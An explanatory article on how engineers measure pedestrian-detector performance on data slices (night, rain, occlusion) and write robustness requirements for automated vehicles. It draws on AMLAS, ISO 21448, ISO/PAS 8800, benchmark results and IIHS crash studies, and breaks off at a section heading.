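# Using performance on data slices to set robustness requirements for perception models

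## Perception models, data slices and robustness requirements

A perception model is a learned model that turns readings from cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into information about the surroundings, such as where pedestrians are or which part of the road is free. An automated vehicle uses this information to plan its braking and steering, so if the model misses a pedestrian, the vehicle may not brake. How often the model misses pedestrians depends on the light, the weather, the distance and the state of the lens. Engineers therefore measure the model's performance on slices, which are subsets of test data defined by a condition such as night or thick fog. They also write robustness requirements, which specify the range of conditions over which the model must maintain a given level of performance.

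*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) examines a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing and must stop if somebody is crossing. A stereo camera above the rear-view mirror delivers 30 images a second, each 1280 by 960 pixels, and a neural network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around every pedestrian it finds. The car depends on these boxes to stop in time.

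### Scoring the boxes

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the correct boxes for the same images, called ground truth, which usually come from human labellers. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a detection at an IoU threshold of 0.5, a common choice, but as a failure at 0.7, so a requirement that omits the threshold is incomplete.

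Matching yields three counts, which Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, define in plain terms. A true positive (TP) is an existing object that the system perceives, a false negative (FN) is an object it misses, and a false positive (FP) is a ghost, a detection with no real object behind it. Three ratios follow:

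- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

If the test images contain 100 pedestrians and the detector outputs 95 boxes, of which 90 match, recall is 90%, the miss rate is 10% and precision is about 95%.

Object detection has no false positive rate in the textbook sense, because an image has no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent, so true negatives cannot be usefully counted. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) therefore count false positives per image in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is their open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians, which runs in a simulator. Its false positives per image may not exceed 0.1% within 80 metres.

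Detectors also give each box a confidence score, and engineers choose a cut-off below which the system ignores the box. Raising the cut-off reduces false detections but increases missed objects. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off varies. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over object classes and, in some benchmarks, over IoU thresholds.

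In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) require a stop-sign detector to reach an mAP of at least 0.90. They use this threshold to represent three requirements derived for the component: correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, a ghost sign in under 1% of frames, and a position within 1.2 metres of the truth. They accept that someone must then show that an mAP of 0.90 ensures all three. This is hard to do with a single score, because misses and ghost detections cause different harm. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as a more severe hazard than ghost braking, but one that the driver can still counter by braking, while ghost braking gives the driver no chance to respond. Separate counts of misses and ghost detections are usually easier to defend in a safety requirement.

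The unit for counting misses needs the same care. A car receives many frames of the same pedestrian, and missing the pedestrian in one frame may do no harm. Gauerhof and colleagues allow the detector to miss an object in at most one frame in five, because the next component in their car ignores single-frame changes. Similarly, SMIRK requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. If misses were independent from frame to frame, this rule would be stricter than SMIRK's other limit, a false negative rate of 7% within 50 metres. A 7% miss rate would break the sequence rule in about 4% of sequences, four times the allowance, and the detector would need a miss rate near 3% to pass.

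### The operational design domain and the slice

Testers can compute any of these figures over all their images or only some of them. Which images should count depends first on where the makers intend the car to drive, which is called the operational design domain (ODD). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition from the standard SAE J3016, which describes the ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers design a driving system, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

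ODDs vary widely in scope. Gauerhof and colleagues assume UK roads in daylight, with variable weather. SMIRK's ODD is much narrower and covers only a single-lane rural road in clear daytime weather, with a clean sensor, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. We can infer almost nothing about performance in Gauerhof and colleagues' ODD from a 7% miss rate in SMIRK's.

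A slice is a subset of data that satisfies a stated condition. Engineers can write it as a rule over tags, the labels that say which conditions apply to a sample:

night AND rain AND pedestrian partly hidden

The miss rate on this slice is the number of missed pedestrians who satisfy the rule, divided by the number of all pedestrians who satisfy it. The slice lies outside the ODD of the car described by Gauerhof and colleagues. That car has to revert to a fail-safe or manual mode in these conditions, so its detector does not have to handle the slice. If a car's ODD includes night driving, its detector does have to handle it.

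Of the three conditions in the rule, night and rain describe the whole image, while "partly hidden" describes a single pedestrian. Recall and miss rate work for both kinds of condition because they are calculated over real pedestrians. Precision works only for image conditions because it also counts false positives, which match no real pedestrian and so cannot be classed as partly hidden or not. False positives therefore have to be measured by image condition, for example as the number per image at night in rain.

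A rule of this kind is also coarser than it sounds. Abrecht and colleagues argue that an ODD can only be a high-level description in human terms, because the number of possible combinations becomes practically infinite as the description approaches single pixels. The same is true of a slice. "Night and rain" includes both a lit high street in drizzle and an unlit lane in a downpour, so the miss rate on that slice is still an average over different conditions, though a narrower range of them than in the full dataset.

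### Performance, robustness and the statement that joins them

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a framework for turning measurements like these into requirements, and most of the work discussed here builds on it. AMLAS is a six-stage process from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the second stage, engineers translate the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the model, and these must always include two kinds.

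Performance requirements set numerical targets. The AMLAS examples include locating a feature within 5 pixels of its actual position and identifying any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements cover variation in the input. For example, the component must perform as required over the defined range of lighting and identify a person whatever their pose towards the camera. SMIRK makes the same distinction, with numerical performance requirements and robustness requirements that the detector identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance, and perform as required in every situation within the ODD.

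Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as the ability to perform well on inputs that are different from, but similar to, those in the training data. Under this definition, whether drizzle is a robustness problem depends on whether the developer trained the model on similar conditions. It would be more useful to a vehicle maker to set the range of conditions by where the car drives. In a 2025 survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that robustness still lacks a formal definition and that AMLAS offers no detailed method for writing the requirements it calls for.

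Keeping the two lists apart also leaves a practical gap, because the robustness list contains no numbers and the performance list contains few conditions beyond distance. In SMIRK's simulator, a pedestrian has one of eight appearances, seven adults and a child. On a test set with equal numbers of each appearance, a detector that found every adult and only 44% of the children would find 93% of pedestrians overall, enough to meet the accuracy target. It would seem to fail the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, but that requirement sets no minimum detection rate for a tester to check.

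The stop-sign example has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Paterson and colleagues require the mAP of 0.90 to hold over a table of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, each with three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. An engineer could read this as applying to each combination, to each factor separately, or to the overall average, which are very different requirements.

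In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), also from York, propose ending the separation. They argue that performance and robustness are inherently coupled, and that a single safety requirement should state both a performance demand and the conditions under which it must hold. Their example extends the crossing case. When the vehicle is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position, under all conditions in a named set. The first set is a camera with no degradation, and further sets come from a grid of camera noise factors. The sets, which they describe as slices of the intended operating context, should together span all of it.

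The difference from an overall score is easy to state. Let m(S) be the share of pedestrians the detector finds on slice S, let t be the required level, and suppose the slices divide the test set without overlap. An overall requirement constrains only a weighted average:

w₁·m(S₁) + w₂·m(S₂) + … + wₙ·m(Sₙ) ≥ t

where each weight is the slice's share of the pedestrians in the test set. The joined form demands m(Sₖ) ≥ t for every slice k. A good result in daylight can no longer pay for a bad one at night, and a failure comes with the name of the condition in which it occurred.

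The York example is not yet a testable requirement, because "shall identify pedestrians" gives no detection rate and no detector finds everyone. With numbers from Gauerhof and colleagues, one requirement for a car that drives at night might read: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, at night, in rain, with the pedestrian partly hidden, the detector misses a pedestrian on the crossing or within one metre of it in no more than one frame in five, and places them within 50 centimetres of their true position. Deciding whether one in five is the right figure for that condition requires an analysis of the whole vehicle.

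Even the 50-metre figure needs checking, although later papers repeat it. Gauerhof and colleagues derive it from a car travelling at 60 km/h that slows by about 20 km/h per second on a damp road. Such a car stops in three seconds and covers about 25 metres. The other 25 metres would have to be an allowance for delay or a safety margin, unless the braking is gentler than stated.

The proposal is a position paper and reports no trial on a real detector. It identifies scale as the open problem, since every added factor multiplies the number of condition sets, and leaves the question of which sets to test first to future work. A list of conditions also covers only the ones someone thought to include. Hawkins and colleagues concede that in an open environment it is very hard to formalise even a credible set of concrete safety requirements, let alone a complete one. The joined form does not solve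 this problem, but it makes an omission easier to spot than a phrase like "all situations" would.

Robustness in this sense differs from resistance to inputs crafted to fool the model, such as a printed patch that makes a detector miss a stop sign. Engineers can estimate how often it rains, but an attacker deliberately picks the worst case. Mathematical guarantees for small changes to an image also do not extend to weather. Hawkins and colleagues remark that proving a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 on one sample does little to show that it tolerates rain. Borg and colleagues leave attacks out of SMIRK's safety case because the standard they follow, ISO 21448, excludes them.

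### What the standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to the crossing detector. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without such faults, as when a working detector misses a pedestrian in the rain. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adds guidance for AI components and is meant to be used with the other two. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) does not apply ISO 21448 to a model that estimates battery charge, on the grounds that the system has no complex sensors, but that exemption would not extend to a camera-based detector.

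Abrecht and colleagues describe the causal chain on which ISO 21448 rests. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in a component, which makes the component's output wrong, and this may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In the crossing example, night rain could be the triggering condition, the network's poor handling of reflections the insufficiency, the missed pedestrian the wrong output, and the failure to brake the hazardous behaviour. Developers must identify such conditions, verify that the system copes with the known hazardous scenarios, validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and continue monitoring after release. Slices suit the first two tasks well because a slice is a known condition with data attached, but unknown scenarios by definition have no slice yet.

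ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the model more directly. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving AI safety requirements from the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, definitions of the input space, desired safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports that the specification's life cycle also includes checks on the quality and coverage of training and test data.

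None of this gives the engineer a list of slices or a required performance level for any of them. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues find that existing frameworks, including ISO 21448 and AMLAS, recognise robustness but do not specify how to identify the full range of degraded conditions. Hoss and colleagues found in 2021 that the earlier edition of ISO 21448 listed aspects of perception to consider in testing but did not specify the tests. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this breakdown cannot be taken for granted for cars that drive themselves and call on the driver only when needed. Aviation has the same difficulty. Pai (2025) writes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the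 relationship between system safety objectives and a model's metrics is often unclear.

The engineer is left with six steps:

1. Choose the slices and define each by a rule.
2. Get data for every slice, with labels and tags.
3. Measure the model on each slice and state the uncertainty.
4. Search for weak slices that nobody listed.
5. Set the performance that each slice needs.
6. Write the requirement and check whether the model meets it.

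## What an aggregate score shows and what it hides

These six steps take far more work than computing one score for a whole test set. Whether they are worth the effort depends on what the single score leaves out, much of which can be shown with simple arithmetic.

### The score as a weighted sum

When the slices divide the test set without overlap, the overall miss rate is a weighted average of the slice results, just as the overall detection rate was:

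E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here eₖ is the miss rate on slice k, and wₖ is again the slice's share of the pedestrians. The weights depend only on the makeup of the test set. If the recording cars drove mostly during office hours and 90% of the labelled pedestrians appear in daylight, daylight has a weight of 0.9, even if the finished car will work as a taxi at night.

The formula gives the exact miss rate but only a rough estimate of average precision. A tester who pools rainy and sunny images ranks the detections from both together by confidence, so confident false detections in the rain also reduce what the sunny images contribute to average precision.

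A miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so a slice can add at most its own weight to the overall figure. If 1% of the pedestrians stand in thick fog and the detector misses every one of them, the overall miss rate rises by one percentage point at most. We can also turn this around and ask what a known overall miss rate implies about a slice:

eₖ ≤ E / wₖ

If a model misses 5% of all pedestrians, its miss rate on a slice containing half of them can be at most 10%. On a slice containing a tenth of them, the miss rate could be as high as 50%. On a slice containing less than 5% of them, the model could miss every pedestrian, so the overall score places no limit on the slice's miss rate.

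Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) give an example from image classification in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They ran a publicly available network on 202,599 photographs of celebrities and checked only whether it recognised each one as a picture of a person. It was right 94.4% of the time. On the 2,947 photographs labelled in the dataset as women wearing hats, it was wrong 69% of the time, probably because it took the hat for the main object. These photographs make up 1.5% of the set, so classifying them all correctly would have raised overall accuracy only to 95.4%.

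### The same model, a different mix

The weights also affect comparisons. An invented example has two detectors and two test sets, with 10% of pedestrians at night in one set and 50% in the other.

| | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night | Overall, 10% at night | Overall, 50% at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 12% |
| Detector B | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

Detector A's miss rate more than doubles between the two test sets, although the detector is the same. A is better than B on the first set but worse on the second, and their miss rates are equal when one pedestrian in six appears at night. A manufacturer choosing between them on the first test set would pick A, which misses twice as many pedestrians at night as B.

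If one detector is better than another on every slice and both run on the same test set, it also has the better aggregate score, whatever the mix of slices. This is not guaranteed when two suppliers each report results on their own data. For example, a third detector that misses 3% by day and 15% at night beats A in both conditions, yet it misses 9% on the half-night set, while A misses 5.6% on the mostly daytime one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

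### Half the misses in a seventh of the pedestrians

Gannamaneni and colleagues also tested a pedestrian detector, a publicly available version of the widely used Faster R-CNN design, on images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They tagged each pedestrian with attributes such as age, clothing colour and blur, and ran an algorithm that searches for tag combinations with high error rates. The worst of the five weakest slices it returned consists of pedestrians who are partly hidden and whose image is not blurry. It has 319 members, or 14.2% of the pedestrians studied. After a correction for wrong tags, the error rate on this slice is 0.2206, which is 0.1636 above the average. The overall rate and the slice's share of the errors follow:

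overall error = 0.2206 − 0.1636 = 0.057

share of all errors = 0.142 × 0.2206 / 0.057 ≈ 0.55

The detector missed about 128 of some 2,240 pedestrians, including about 70 in this slice. It missed about 3% of pedestrians outside the slice. A report giving only the overall miss rate of 5.7% would describe neither group well.

The figure of one half is rough. The tags came from another neural network, and when the researchers checked 60 images tagged "not blurry", they estimated that only 48% of such tags were right. The corrected rates are also inconsistent. They imply about 107 misses among pedestrians tagged as not blurry and wearing dark clothes, but only about 98 among all those tagged as not blurry, a group that includes the first. The occlusion labels are more dependable because they came with the dataset. Since the "not blurry" tag is so often wrong, it would be unwise to conclude that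 sharp images are harder for this detector, even though all five of the weakest slices include that tag.

The researchers had also removed small pedestrians before they started, because small images are hard to tag and the people in them are usually far away and less urgent for braking. Size also affects detection so strongly that it would have dominated the search. Excluding them was sensible, but it means that the detector's 5.7% miss rate covers only the larger pedestrians in BDD100K. Including the small ones would very likely raise it.

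### Robustness benchmarks average too

A benchmark built to measure robustness might seem to avoid the problem, since its whole purpose is to test difficult conditions. Most such benchmarks still end in an average. The model for many of them is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took a standard set of photographs and applied 15 artificial corruptions, including fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption c they added up the model's error rates E over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick:

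CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

Here A is AlexNet's error rate. The mean corruption error is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, so a model with the same error rate as AlexNet on every corruption scores 100%.

Fog therefore has a weight of one fifteenth whether the product will be used in a desert or on a foggy coast. If a model has a corruption error of 60% on the other 14 corruptions and 100% on fog, its mean corruption error is 62.7%, compared with 60% for a model whose error is 60% on all 15. Equal weights are reasonable for comparing classifiers, which is what the benchmark was designed for, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a car can drive in fog.

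*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports results for each condition separately, so differences that a mean would hide are visible. It uses nuScenes-C, a version of the nuScenes driving dataset with simulated fog, snow, sunlight, rain and night at five levels of severity. The detectors it tests include BEVFusion-MIT, which merges camera images and lidar readings into a single map seen from above, and CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone. On unaltered data, BEVFusion-MIT reaches an mAP of 66.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, and CenterPoint reaches 56.3. The table gives the mean over the five severity levels, calculated from the paper's results, and the value at the highest level.

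| Simulated condition | BEVFusion-MIT, mean | BEVFusion-MIT, heaviest | CenterPoint, mean | CenterPoint, heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 34.7 |
| Snow | 28.8 | 0.5 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Sunlight | 61.1 | 56.3 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Rain | 54.3 | 37.4 | 45.9 | 36.7 |
| Night | 62.8 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| All 25 settings | 53.4 | | 45.6 | |

By its mean score of 53.4, BEVFusion-MIT loses about a fifth of its performance in bad weather, but it detects almost nothing in the heaviest snow. The mean of 28.8 for snow also hides a wide range, from a usable 59.4 in the lightest snow to 7.0 and 0.5 at the two heaviest levels.

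The two detectors also swap rank, with CenterPoint slightly ahead at the third step of snow and clearly ahead at the fourth, where it scores 11.9 against 7.0. In practice this reversal matters less than the collapse in scores, because neither detector is fit for driving in fourth-step snow. CenterPoint would also need more than two thirds of the weight to fall on fourth-step snow to come out ahead in an average with clear weather.

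Zhang and colleagues simulated night by darkening the camera images and leaving the lidar data unchanged, while their simulated snow also adds false lidar points. Part of the gap between 62.1 at night and 0.5 in snow may therefore come from how they simulated each condition. The mAP is an average over object classes, so none of these figures shows the result for pedestrians alone.

Sensor failures produce a wider spread of scores. On nuScenes-R, a companion benchmark that simulates faulty sensors, BEVFusion-MIT scores 56.2 after losing all six cameras and 41.2 when the lidar is reduced to four beams. It scores 34.3 when half the objects fail to return lidar points and 20.2 when the lidar's view is narrowed. When the lidar fails completely, it scores 0.0, even though all six cameras still work. The mean of the five scores is about 30, which is perhaps close to the score for missing objects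 but not to the other four.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the zero to a detector that relies too heavily on lidar during training and never learns to work without it. They add a camera-only processing path, and the modified detector scores 32.8 without lidar. On undisturbed data, the modification raises the mAP by only 1.4 points, from 66.9 to 68.3. A buyer who compared the two versions on a standard benchmark would see this small improvement but not that the original scores zero when the lidar fails. Neither version handles the heaviest snow, where the modified one scores 2.5.

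### Emergency braking in the dark

Crash statistics can also hide a condition in which a system performs poorly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied whether automatic emergency braking for pedestrians reduces crashes on real roads. In such a system, a perception component detects people ahead, and the car warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not react. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared vehicles with and without the system, using car models on which it was optional.

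The full report is attached to *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), sent to the American road safety regulator. The data came from police reports in 18 states from 2017 to 2020. One analysis counted pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year and allowed for differences in drivers and headlights. Insurance records do not include how much a car is driven in the dark, so Cicchino needed another method to estimate the system's effect in each lighting condition. She compared pedestrian crashes with crashes in which another vehicle struck the car from behind, which a pedestrian system should not affect. If the ratio of pedestrian crashes to these rear-end crashes is lower for cars with the system than for cars without it, the difference is an estimate of the system's effect.

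Across all conditions, the system was associated with 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, depending on the method. The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% at dawn, at dusk or under street lighting. There was no evidence of a benefit in darkness without street lighting, at speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), the study covered nearly 1,500 crashes, but only about 650 had the details needed for this breakdown. A sample of that size could have been too small to detect a modest benefit in the dark.

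The overall reduction is accurate for the crashes in the study but misleading as a guide to saving lives. In 2020, unlit darkness accounted for about 14% of American pedestrian crashes and about 36% of the fatal ones. If the system prevents 32.5% of crashes in lit conditions and none in unlit darkness, the reduction over all crashes is 0.86 × 32.5%, or about 28%, close to what Cicchino measured. For fatal crashes, the reduction is only 0.64 × 32.5%, or about 21%, assuming the system works as well against fatal crashes as against others in the same light. Cicchino's direct estimates for serious and fatal crashes are 3% and 21%, but neither differs reliably from zero, so they cannot confirm or rule out a smaller reduction in fatal crashes.

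Crash data describe whole vehicles and do not prove that perception is the part that fails, but track tests suggest that it is. When IIHS repeated its daytime pedestrian test in full darkness with eight small SUVs, most did worse than in daylight, especially with low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen that used only radar, which needs no light. It performed about the same in the dark, though it had been the worst of the group in daylight. Surprisingly, good headlights did not clearly distinguish the SUVs that performed well in the dark from those that did not.

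IIHS introduced an official night test in August 2022. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Few Vehicles Excel in New Nighttime Pedestrian Autobrake Test* (2022) reports that 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, while more than half earned only a basic score or no credit.

Newer cars seem to do better. In 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA repeated night tests it first ran in 2019. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the cars avoided the dummy in none of the night tests in 2019 and in 60% of them in 2025. This is encouraging, but according to The Brake Report, the 2025 tests involved four cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) on a closed course. They cannot replace a new study of real crashes. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, which analyses 5,894 IIHS test runs with vehicles up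 to model year 2023, still starts from the premise that the safety benefits do not appear at night.

### What only an aggregate can provide

A city deciding whether to admit a fleet of automated taxis will still want to know how many people the fleet is likely to injure in a year, which a list of miss rates by condition does not show. Topan, Anand and colleagues describe how the chip maker NVIDIA gathers safety evidence for automated vehicles in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. They write that most safety targets derive from human driving and require evidence of no more than one fatality in every 10 million to 100 million hours. Such a target is an aggregate because it covers all the hours a vehicle drives, easy and difficult alike.

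Their condition for using such a total is that the data must follow the distribution of driving expected from customers. A dataset with too many motorway miles, in their example, cannot support a claim about junctions in a city. In terms of the weighted sum, the share wₖ of each slice in the test set has to match its exposure xₖ, which is how often the condition occurs in the intended use:

expected miss rate in use = x₁e₁ + x₂e₂ + … + xₙeₙ

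Calculating an overall miss rate from slice results requires knowing the exposure to each slice. Detector A misses 4% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, whichever car it is in. Its overall miss rate is 4.8% in a commuter's car that encounters 5% of its pedestrians at night, but more than doubles to 10.4% in a taxi that encounters 40% of its pedestrians at night.

In practice, slices also overlap. A partly hidden pedestrian in the rain at night belongs to the night, rain and occlusion slices, so if the model misses that pedestrian, adding up the misses from all three slices counts the same miss three times. To get a correct total, testers need each pedestrian to appear in exactly one slice, but the slices that interest a safety engineer seldom meet that condition.

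An aggregate score computed on a random sample of real driving also covers conditions nobody thought of. If one pedestrian in a thousand is pushing a wheelbarrow, about one in a thousand in the sample will be too, and the score will count any misses even though no engineer wrote a rule for wheelbarrows. A set of slices leaves these misses out unless somebody adds a slice for everything else.

Testers can sometimes have both a realistic mix and enough rare cases. For example, they can collect extra night data, measure the miss rate there, and apply the exposure weights when they calculate the total. Topan and colleagues take a related approach, using real driving logs for claims about the customer's total and adding modified or synthetic scenes so that rare but foreseeable situations appear often enough to examine.

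Reweighting can still give a wrong result, because a slice is itself an average. If the extra night recordings all come from lit city streets but the customers drive on unlit country roads, the correct weight for "night" will be applied to the wrong miss rate. The error could be large, since the study of emergency braking found very different results in lit and unlit darkness.

### Acceptable totals and unequal risk

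Even if an aggregate score weights each slice perfectly by exposure, the result can be unacceptable when the failures fall mainly on one group. Topan and colleagues call this "risk transfer" and require testers to show that it has not happened. Their example, from Philip Koopman's book *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, is a hypothetical automated vehicle that is safer than human drivers overall, but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

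As a hypothetical example, suppose human drivers injure 10 people per million encounters, whatever the pedestrian is wearing. An automated fleet injures 4 per million among ordinary pedestrians and 60 per million among people in vests, such as road workers and breakdown crews, who account for 2% of encounters. The fleet's overall rate is 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 60, or about 5 per million. That is about half the rate for human drivers, even though people in vests face six times the risk.

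The vest example is plausible. AAA also dressed its dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. AASHTO Journal reports that at night the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The average result for the four cars would give a driver no reason to suspect that reflective clothing could make a pedestrian harder for a car to detect.

Gannamaneni and colleagues found that an overall miss rate may hide a weakness on pedestrians with dark skin. They tested SETR, a network that labels each pixel of an image, on pedestrians from the Cityscapes street dataset. By their corrected estimates, it missed 5.9% of pedestrians with dark skin, against about 1.5% overall. This group made up 13% of the pedestrians and, on those figures, about half of all the misses. The evidence is weak because only about 55% of the "dark skin" tags were right in a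 manual check, the test images included the dataset's training images, and the corrected rates again conflict with one another. A manufacturer still has good reason to repeat the measurement with reliable labels, because an overall miss rate of 1.5% would otherwise look like a success.

A limit on the aggregate score cannot rule out either problem. Ruling one out requires a separate limit for the group concerned and test data that identify its members. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance that vests or skin colour matter, and have the pedestrians in the test data tagged for them.

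## Choosing and defining the slices

Engineers choosing slices in advance can start from three kinds of existing list. Taxonomies of operating conditions cover roads, weather and traffic. Hazard checklists describe how an image can mislead an algorithm, and catalogues of noise factors describe how a camera degrades. Engineers can also generate more slices with a language model, as in the RISC testing protocol, or use algorithms to search test results for groups on which the perception model performs poorly. Each slice must be defined precisely enough that two people would sort the same image the same way.

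### Conditions on the road

The international standard for describing an ODD is ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023). Its public draft (*Road Vehicles*, 2022) has nearly the same structure as a British specification, BSI's *PAS 1883* (2020). Both divide the ODD into scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions; and dynamic elements, which are the traffic and the car itself.

To get from a taxonomy to slices, the engineer goes down the list and records whether the car must handle each entry, and up to what limit. Each entry that the car must handle is a candidate slice, and each limit is an edge that no slice should straddle. For weather and light, BSI suggests these bands:

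| Condition | Measured by | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | mm per hour | light under 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above |
| Snow | visibility | light over 1 km, moderate 0.5 to 1 km, heavy under 0.5 km |
| Ambient light | lux | day over 2,000, low light 1 to 2,000, night under 1 |

Under the ISO draft, an ODD that includes an entry also includes everything below it in the hierarchy. A manufacturer who writes "rain" with no limit has therefore promised that the car works in a cloudburst, and needs a slice to test that. If the car can handle only light rain, up to 2.5 mm an hour, the manufacturer has to state that limit in the ODD. The draft also calls for tests across the ODD boundary and beyond it, so this car would need a slice for rain just above 2.5 mm an hour.

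Neither document helps prioritize attributes, since both treat them all as equally important. They also include pedestrians only as a type of traffic, with no entry for those who are partly hidden or wear reflective vests, although both conditions made a large difference in the tests described earlier.

### Ways an image can mislead an algorithm

Hazard checklists cover some of what the taxonomies leave out. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted hazard and operability analysis, a method from the chemical industry in which experts combine each property of a system with guide words and ask what could go wrong. They followed light from its sources through the air to the objects, then through the lens and sensor to the algorithm. They described these stages with 52 parameters and applied 17 guide words, including "no", "more", "less" and "part of", to each parameter.

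Applying "less" to the transparency of the air gives fog, and applying "more" to the intensity of a light source gives overexposure. Applying "close" to reflecting objects gives a less obvious hazard, a reflected scene that the algorithm treats as real. At a crossing, this could be a pedestrian's reflection in the side of a bus. The experts spent a year on the 884 combinations and produced 947 meaningful entries. There are more entries than combinations because some combinations have several meanings.

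Most entries do not apply to any given task. For stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, six experts judged 552 entries irrelevant and could not decide on another 106, which left 289. KITTI, a well-known set of street images, contained 76 of the 289, more than either of the two indoor datasets examined.

The experts also marked the hazardous areas in the images, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on the three datasets. In all 18 comparisons, the error rate was higher in the marked areas than in the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed boxes of similar size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. This is good evidence that the experts can recognise difficult areas, although the algorithms were not pedestrian detectors and the test could not reveal hazards that the experts had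 missed. The KITTI results are the least reliable, because the laser scanner that supplied the ground truth also performed poorly on reflections and dark surfaces.

The generic wording caused trouble in use, because analysts read the same entry in different ways. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, therefore rewrote the list for stereo vision as 117 specific descriptions of what an image must contain. They found 48 of these in the datasets they examined, while 50 appeared in none, including dried mud on one lens and a lens with a visible crack. (The experts disagreed about the rest, or the images were unsuitable.)

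They also wanted the affected area to be large enough to matter, for example at least 1/64 of the image. That minimum suits an algorithm that estimates distance at every pixel, but it would work poorly for the crossing detector. In a 1280 by 960 image, 1/64 is 19,200 pixels, while a pedestrian's box of 40 by 100 pixels covers only 4,000, so glare could hide the pedestrian completely and still fall below the minimum.

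*WildDash* describes a driving benchmark that turns such hazards into slices. Each image is rated "none", "low" or "high" for each hazard, and a model's scores are compared across these levels. On the WildDash results page, three listed models lose between 33% and 39% of their score to windscreen effects and between 20% and 28% to underexposure. These losses are probably somewhat too large, because the formula divides the worse of the "low" and "high" scores by the better of the "none" and "low" scores. If a hazard had no effect and chance alone produced scores of 29 for "none", 31 for "low" and 30 for "high", the formula would still give a loss of 3%.

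### Camera faults and the York grid

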